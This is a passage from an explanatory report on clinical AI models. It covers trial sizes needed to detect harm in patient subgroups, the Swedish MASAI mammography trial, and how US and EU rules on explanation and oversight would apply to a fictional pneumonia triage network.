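Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks of death. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is about 432 patients with asthma per arm, or 864 in total. Since only 3% of patients have asthma, the trial would have to enrol 864 / 0.03 = 28,800 people.

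The rarer the deaths, the larger the trial:

| Risk of death in the group | Patients needed from the group | Patients needed in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, doubled to 20% | 394 | about 13,000 |
| 5%, doubled to 10% | 864 | about 29,000 |
| 2%, doubled to 4% | 2,278 | about 76,000 |
| 1%, doubled to 2% | 4,632 | about 154,000 |

These figures assume that the researchers already suspect a problem among patients with asthma. If they want to check 20 groups without raising the overall chance of a false alarm, they need a stricter standard for each group, which raises the 29,000 to about 55,000. Randomising whole hospitals instead of patients also increases the number, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. If each hospital contributed 30 patients with asthma and 2% of the variation in deaths came from differences between hospitals, the trial would need about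 58% more people.

A trial needs fewer patients to detect a more harmful error. If the risk rose from 5% to 20%, as in the earlier invented example, about 4,900 patients would be enough, provided that someone examined those with asthma separately. Trials are therefore reasonably good at detecting severe harm in a group that someone has thought to check, but poor at detecting moderate harm in other groups.

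### The Swedish mammography trial

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. The largest breast screening trial it discusses, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022 to one of two ways of reading their mammograms.

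In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images, which is standard practice. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. According to Lund University, the program also marked suspicious areas. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional neural network, a type of image model whose workings people can't read.

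Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table also includes the detection rates from an earlier analysis, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises.

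| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% less reading by radiologists. This is strong evidence, and it doesn't depend on anyone understanding the network.

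The trial met its goal of showing that the interval cancer rate was not more than 20% higher with AI support, but it did not establish that AI lowers the rate. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Most of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% comes from finding more cancers at screening. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the share of cancers found at screening would still have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. The expert panel thinks the extra cancers represent a real benefit and not overdiagnosis, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The published results don't include deaths from breast cancer, which would be a more direct test.

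MASAI tested the network with at least one radiologist looking at every mammogram, not the network alone, and the results might differ in a country where radiologists read images differently. Rudin, Chen and colleagues accept that a model may not need to be interpretable if people can check or change its output afterwards, and a radiologist who can see the same image is in a good position to do that. A doctor who gets a low predicted risk of death can't check it in the same way, because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

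The trial is also a limited precedent for models used to decide which patients go home. Treatment affects whether a patient dies of pneumonia but not whether a mammogram already shows cancer, so treatment confounding is much less of a concern in mammography.

The software has also changed since the MASAI trial, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. In the Norwegian study, version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. The new version is probably at least as good, but nobody has repeated the trial with it, so a hospital that buys it relies partly on a comparison using old images.

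The researchers did check some groups. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that among women with extremely dense breasts, screening found 71.1% of cancers with AI and 60% without it. But even this trial was far too small to rule out harm in a rare group. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group. If the network misread some unusual feature present in 3% of them, that would be about 1,600 women, of whom only about three would have an interval cancer at the usual rate. By the formula above, a trial would need about 890,000 women to detect a doubling of that rate.

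### Which safeguard finds which error?

Besides reading a model and running a randomised trial, a hospital can test accuracy in separate groups of patients, run a silent trial, and monitor results after it starts using the model. In a *silent trial*, the software makes predictions about current patients, but the staff who treat them don't see the predictions. These safeguards find different errors:

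| Error | Likely to find it | Likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded condition looks safe because of past treatment | Reading the model, or switching that input on and off | Accuracy tests, including a silent trial |
| The model predicts the wrong thing, such as cost | Comparing scores with patients' health, group by group | Reading the weights |
| Predicted risks are too low at a new hospital | A silent trial or monitoring | Reading the model |
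| Live data differ from the training records | A silent trial | Testing on old records |
| Staff treat a missing alert as reassurance | A randomised trial | Any test before staff see the output |
| A small group that nobody thought of is harmed | Reading the model, if the group has its own term | A randomised trial of ordinary size |

Testing accuracy separately for each patient group is of limited use for catching the asthma error, because the predictions for patients with asthma were accurate under the care they received. Comparing the model's recommendations with the care doctors gave would be more useful. Among the patients whom the model would have sent home but doctors sent to intensive care, an unusually large number would have asthma.

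A silent trial can produce the same list from current patients before the model affects anyone. It would also expose practical faults that a test on old records can't. The pneumonia data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, and a silent trial would soon have shown what the model did with an ordinary reading of 80. But because nobody acts on the model's advice in a silent trial, it can't show how staff respond to that advice or what happens to patients who go home because of it, whereas a randomised trial can show both.

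Monitoring can miss a model's errors in a small group of patients unless the hospital counts that group separately. Suppose a hospital sends home 2,000 patients whom the model gave a 5% risk of death, and 60 of them have asthma and a true risk of 20%. The hospital expects 100 deaths and records about 109, a difference that could easily be chance. If it counts the patients with asthma separately, it sees 12 deaths where it expected three. That is far too many to be chance, but the hospital learns this only after nine more patients have died than the model predicted.

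## What must a clinical system explain before it is used?

A hospital can choose to run a silent trial or count deaths among patients with asthma separately, but the law sets the checks that hospitals and software makers must do. In December 2026, none of the main American or European rules required a clinical model to be readable. They called for different combinations of documents about the model, help with interpreting its output, and a person who makes the decision.

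Suppose a company wants to sell PneumoHome, a fictional neural network trained on the records of 20,000 patients hospitalized with pneumonia. An emergency doctor enters a patient's age, medical history, vital signs, blood results and the radiologist's written report, and PneumoHome displays either "treat at home" or "admit". The network has learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, and nobody at the company has noticed.

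### The American exemption for software a doctor can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and these can include software. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on which software qualifies. It must meet all four of these criteria:

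1. It doesn't process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that nobody relies primarily on the software to make a decision about a patient.

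Software that advises patients directly can't use the exemption, because the recommendations have to go to a health professional.

The fourth criterion is the closest that American device law comes to requiring an explanation, but it leaves open what counts as the basis of a recommendation. According to National Law Review, the FDA recommends that makers tell doctors who the software is for, what inputs it needs, and, in plain language, how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The FDA also recommends that the software give doctors relevant information about the particular patient, including anything unknown.

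A program that matches patients against a written guideline can easily meet these recommendations, since the doctor can check its advice against the guideline. A doctor using a neural network can read how the developers trained and tested it and still not know why it recommended home treatment for a particular patient. The maker judges first whether that is enough, because software that isn't a device needs no application to the FDA.

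If the software counts as a medical device, the maker usually needs the FDA's permission to sell it. The maker has to show that the product is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market or, for a new kind of product, that its benefits outweigh its risks. Many black-box products have met one of these standards.

The four criteria are in a statute, so the FDA can change only how it interprets and enforces them. Its 2022 guidance read the exemption narrowly. King & Spalding's *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* argued that the agency had added conditions to the third criterion that Congress never wrote. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) counts the chairman of the Senate's health committee among the critics. An FDA chart under the 2022 guidance gave lists of options as an example of exempt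 output and treated risk scores and time-critical outputs as signs of a device.

The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment. The policy covers functions that provide one clinically appropriate output, according to FDA slides. The criterion on independent review remains.

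Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA did not ask for public comment. They add that the guidance doesn't specifically mention artificial intelligence, although the agency's commissioner promoted the guidance as a way to encourage AI innovation. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports that, a day later, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices.

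### Model cards and their removal

Another American rule applied to the electronic record systems through which many predictive tools reach doctors. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies these systems, and 99% of hospitals reported having a certified one in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

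Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that, from January 2025, a certified system that offered a predictive tool had to give its users 31 facts about the tool. These included who built and paid for it, the patients it was for, its known risks, the data it had learned from, how well it performed, and how the developer would monitor it. ONC called this information a "model card". Developers also had to assess and manage the tool's risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet Decision Support Interventions* (2024) shows that the rule covered both long-established intensive care scores and large language models.

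The model card was documentation for the hospital and its staff. It didn't explain individual predictions or restrict the kind of model a developer could use. It also applied only to tools that came with certified software, so a company that sold a tool separately could avoid it.

ONC published a rule removing these duties on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, just under two years after the duties began. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) notes that ONC had proposed dropping 34 of its 60 certification criteria but dropped only 14 after objections. The final rule still removes the model card requirement. Hospitals can ask for the same information in their contracts, and the FDA's rules and anti-discrimination laws continue to apply where relevant.

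Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, one of those anti-discrimination laws, covers health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation under it requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. This duty applies whether or not the tool is a device.

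### When an insurer makes the decision

Since 2024, Medicare Advantage plans, including those that use tools such as nH Predict, have had to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a doctor or another professional with relevant expertise must review the case.

In a February 2024 memo, the Medicare agency explained how this applies to algorithms. A plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, but it can't end that care or refuse a hospital admission based on an algorithm alone.

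California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, places similar requirements on state-regulated health insurers. Only a doctor or another qualified professional, not software, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer that uses software in these reviews must ensure that the software uses the patient's own medical history and doesn't rely solely on group data. State regulators can inspect the software, and the insurer must periodically review its performance and outcomes.

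The ban on relying solely on group data is better read as a rule about the decision, requiring someone to consider facts about the patient that the model may not have. It can't be a ban on statistical models, since every such model gets its weights from other people's records. SB 1120 generally doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage plans, because federal law overrides most state rules for them.

Both sets of rules protect patients only when an insurer refuses something. If an emergency doctor follows PneumoHome's advice and never asks for a bed, the insurer has nothing to refuse, and the required review by a professional never happens.

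### European duties, present and postponed

In the European Union, PneumoHome would be a medical device under the 2017 Medical Device Regulation. The regulation classifies software used for treatment decisions by how much harm a wrong decision could do. A mistaken recommendation to stay at home could kill someone with pneumonia, so PneumoHome would probably be in one of the two highest risk classes.

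Before selling the product, the company would need approval from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that governments authorise to examine devices. It would have to provide clinical evidence that the product is safe and works for its intended purpose, describe the remaining risks in the instructions, and keep collecting evidence after sale. None of these duties requires an explanation of each output.

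The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for *high-risk* systems, which include AI medical devices that need a notified body. Three of its articles concern explanation directly:

- Under Article 13, makers must design a system so that the organisation using it can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable".
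- Under Article 14, makers must design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and overrule it.
- Article 86 gives some people affected by a decision a right to an explanation from the organisation that made it.

None of these articles bans black-box models. It is harder to say how much a doctor must understand to "interpret" an output. If interpreting means knowing that "treat at home" stands for a predicted risk below 5%, good instructions are enough. If it means knowing why a particular patient's predicted risk is below 5%, PneumoHome would need a post hoc explanation or a different kind of model. The wording of Article 13 better supports the first reading, because a duty to explain every output would be unlikely to include the words "where applicable".

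The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed regulating AI medical devices mostly through device law, which would give these articles less direct effect on products like PneumoHome.

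### What can a patient ask for?

Makers owe most of these duties to hospitals and regulators. In the United States, a patient sent home from a hospital has no general federal right to know that the hospital used software in making the decision, let alone why the software made its recommendation. Patients have more rights against insurers. When a Medicare Advantage plan refuses care, it must give specific reasons in writing, and the patient can appeal. The plan must explain the refusal, but it doesn't have to describe how an algorithm reached its prediction.

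Article 86 goes further, but it applies only to the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, so being a medical device isn't enough. The list includes emergency patient triage. A hospital that used PneumoHome in its emergency department might have to tell a patient, on request, what part the software played in a decision and what the main elements of that decision were. PneumoHome would probably fall outside Article 86 if a family doctor used it for routine appointments. Patients probably can't rely on the article before December 2027, because it depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk.

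European patients already have a narrower right under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. If an organisation uses automated means alone to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. This probably does not cover decisions by a doctor who examines patients and sometimes overrules PneumoHome. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A hospital that sent home every patient PneumoHome rated as safe would have a hard time arguing that its doctors had made those decisions.

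The rules call for these kinds of explanation and review:

| Rule | Explanation of a single output | Documents about the model | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Patient-specific information recommended | Recommended | Yes |
| FDA review of devices | No general duty | Yes | Depends on the product |
| ONC model card, until 28 December 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Medicare Advantage | Reasons for a refusal only | No model card | Yes, before a refusal |
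| California SB 1120 | No | Written policies, with state inspection | Yes |
| EU device law | No general duty | Yes | Depends on the product |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | As far as users need it to interpret the output | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, for some uses | No | No |

### What professional standards add

Journals, research funders and hospitals can insist on professional standards, even though these aren't law. *TRIPOD+AI* (2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers about clinical prediction models, whether logistic regressions or neural networks. Researchers should describe the data and method, report performance for important groups of patients, and provide enough detail or access for others to test the model, but they don't have to explain individual predictions.

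Under *TRIPOD+AI*, researchers should report, where relevant, which treatments patients received and how the analysis dealt with them. This item bears directly on treatment confounding and would make the developers of a pneumonia model consider the effect of intensive care. But *TRIPOD+AI* is a reporting standard, so they could comply by writing that they had ignored treatment.

*DECIDE-AI* (2022) covers the next stage, when a few clinicians first use a system on real patients. Researchers should report how the system presented its output, what errors occurred, and when and why users did not follow its recommendations. These disagreements are useful evidence even if nobody can explain the model. If doctors keep refusing to send home patients whom the system rates as safe, researchers can look at what those patients have in common.

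*FUTURE-AI* (2025) includes explainability among its six principles, alongside fairness, universality, traceability, usability and robustness. It recommends that developers first ask users whether they need explanations and what kind, then test whether the explanations are correct and how they affect people's decisions. This takes more work than adding a heat map, which did little to protect clinicians from biased models in Jabbour's experiment.

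Device regulators take a similar approach. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued ten principles of good machine learning practice in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum adopted a version in 2025. Under these principles, makers should test how well the person and the model perform together, tell users clearly about the model's limits and its performance in different groups, and monitor the model once it is in use. The principles don't favour interpretable models over black-box ones.

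The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI ethics makes the most general demand for explainability. Developers should make a system as explainable as possible and suit each explanation to the people who receive it. The guidance also accepts that full explainability may reduce accuracy, but it does not say how much accuracy is worth giving up.

### Would PneumoHome's paperwork reveal the asthma pattern?

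In the United States, the company would first try to show that PneumoHome isn't a device. Using the radiologist's written report instead of the X-ray helps with the first criterion, since the FDA lists such reports among acceptable kinds of medical information. The third criterion is harder to meet because the screen gives only one instruction. The FDA's new leniency might not apply to a patient for whom both home and hospital are reasonable choices. The company could avoid this problem by displaying both options, with PneumoHome's recommendation listed first.

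To meet the fourth criterion, the company would write a plain-language description of the training data, the method and the test results. Asthma would appear in the list of inputs, where doctors would expect it. A doctor would see something wrong only if the company also chose to show what influenced each recommendation, with a bar labelled "asthma: lowers risk". The FDA's recommendations are loose enough that the company could leave this out.

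If the FDA decided that PneumoHome was a device, the company would have to submit evidence of its accuracy. The tool would look accurate even in a separate test on patients with asthma, because the test records contain the same low death rate as the training records. An FDA reviewer should ask why a tool for choosing home treatment was trained only on people treated in hospital, but whether that happened would depend on the reviewer.

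A model card would have shown that the model was intended for home treatment but trained on data from inpatients. A hospital statistician who knew about treatment confounding could have spotted the mismatch without seeing the model. The card would not have listed asthma as a known risk, because the company didn't know about it. From 28 December 2026, American hospitals have to ask for this information themselves.

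Section 1557 is the American rule most likely to lead someone to examine the asthma input, although Congress passed it to prevent discrimination. Asthma can count as a disability under American law if it substantially limits a person's breathing. A hospital that took the rule seriously would ask how PneumoHome uses asthma, switch the input on and off for some stored records, and find that the system recommends less care for patients with asthma. But sending the company a questionnaire and filing the answer could also count as "reasonable efforts".

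European device law gives an examiner a stronger reason to ask about treatment, because the company's clinical evidence has to fit the device's intended purpose. Results from 20,000 inpatients don't show that patients would be safe at home. If the notified body demanded a study of patients who followed the advice to go home, the asthma pattern might show up, provided the study was large enough and counted patients with asthma separately. If the notified body accepted accuracy on old hospital records, it would miss the pattern.

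Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act would add little. The instructions could state the AUC correctly for patients with asthma, and a doctor with full power to overrule a recommendation could still have no reason to do so. Article 86 would help even less. A patient would have to know about the software and ask for an explanation after the decision, and the answer would come from a hospital that didn't know about the asthma pattern either.

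Article 10 of the same Act, on training data, is more promising, although it doesn't mention explanations. It requires makers of high-risk systems to state their assumptions about what the data measure, and to look for gaps and for biases that could affect people's health. PneumoHome's developers would have to write something like "we assume that death in hospital measures the danger of staying at home", which a careful reader could object to. Article 10 is also among the postponed duties, so it won't apply to medical devices before August 2028.

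No requirement guarantees that the company would find the pattern. The most useful requirements make someone compare the training data with the intended use or look at how a particular input affects the output. A company can do both with a black-box model. A readable model would make the second task easier, but a company could still meet the legal requirements and miss the pattern if it never asked a doctor to read the model.

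### Should the duties be stricter?

ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility as one reason for its proposal to remove the model card, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The National Law Review adds that developers had told ONC that most clinical users didn't engage with the information. A model card that clinicians don't read doesn't protect patients, and writing it takes time that developers could spend on testing.

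This is good evidence that bedside doctors have little use for a list of 31 facts. It is weaker evidence against publishing the list, because low use among doctors doesn't show whether purchasing committees or hospital statisticians found it useful, and they need to read it only once, before the hospital starts using the tool. Two years was also a short time for hospitals to build the list into their purchasing.

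Cost is another objection. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports a government estimate that the new rule will save more than $1.5 billion. That figure covers all the changes to certification, so the model card accounts for only part of it. Fixed paperwork costs may also be harder for small companies to bear than for large ones, which could leave hospitals with fewer products.

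TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the duties as they were, and that other hospital and clinician groups objected that the burden of vetting AI would fall on providers. Suppose it takes 40 hours to assemble the facts about PneumoHome, and 300 hospitals buy it. If every hospital does the work separately, it takes 12,000 hours in total, whereas the company could do it once in 40. A small rural hospital may also lack both the expertise and the bargaining power to get the answers. Hospitals can't expect lower prices in return, since ONC assumes developers will invest their savings in innovation, according to Legal 500.

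A duty to explain every output would be harder to defend. Companies could satisfy it with heat maps or charts that are easy to produce, and experiments give little reason to expect that these would help doctors catch more mistakes. A legal requirement for readable models would have clearer effects, but it would rule out the kind of network that did well in the Swedish mammography trial. London's argument that a good trial matters more than an explanation is a strong objection to both requirements.

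A narrower duty could avoid most of these objections. Makers of tools that recommend less care could be required to report which inputs lower the predicted risk, and what care the patients with those inputs received in the training data. PneumoHome's developers could identify the inputs by switching each one on and off. With 60 yes-or-no findings, this takes 60 × 2 × 20,000 = 2.4 million predictions, which an ordinary computer could make in minutes if the network is modest in size. The company wouldn't have to publish its weights, and a lung specialist could read the report in an afternoon.

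The second list would be harder to produce, because old records may not show who went to intensive care or how early treatment started. If they don't, the maker would have to admit that it didn't know why patients with asthma had done so well. The method would also work poorly for images and free text. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rules, but according to Legal 500, it is unclear whether those will include new transparency requirements.
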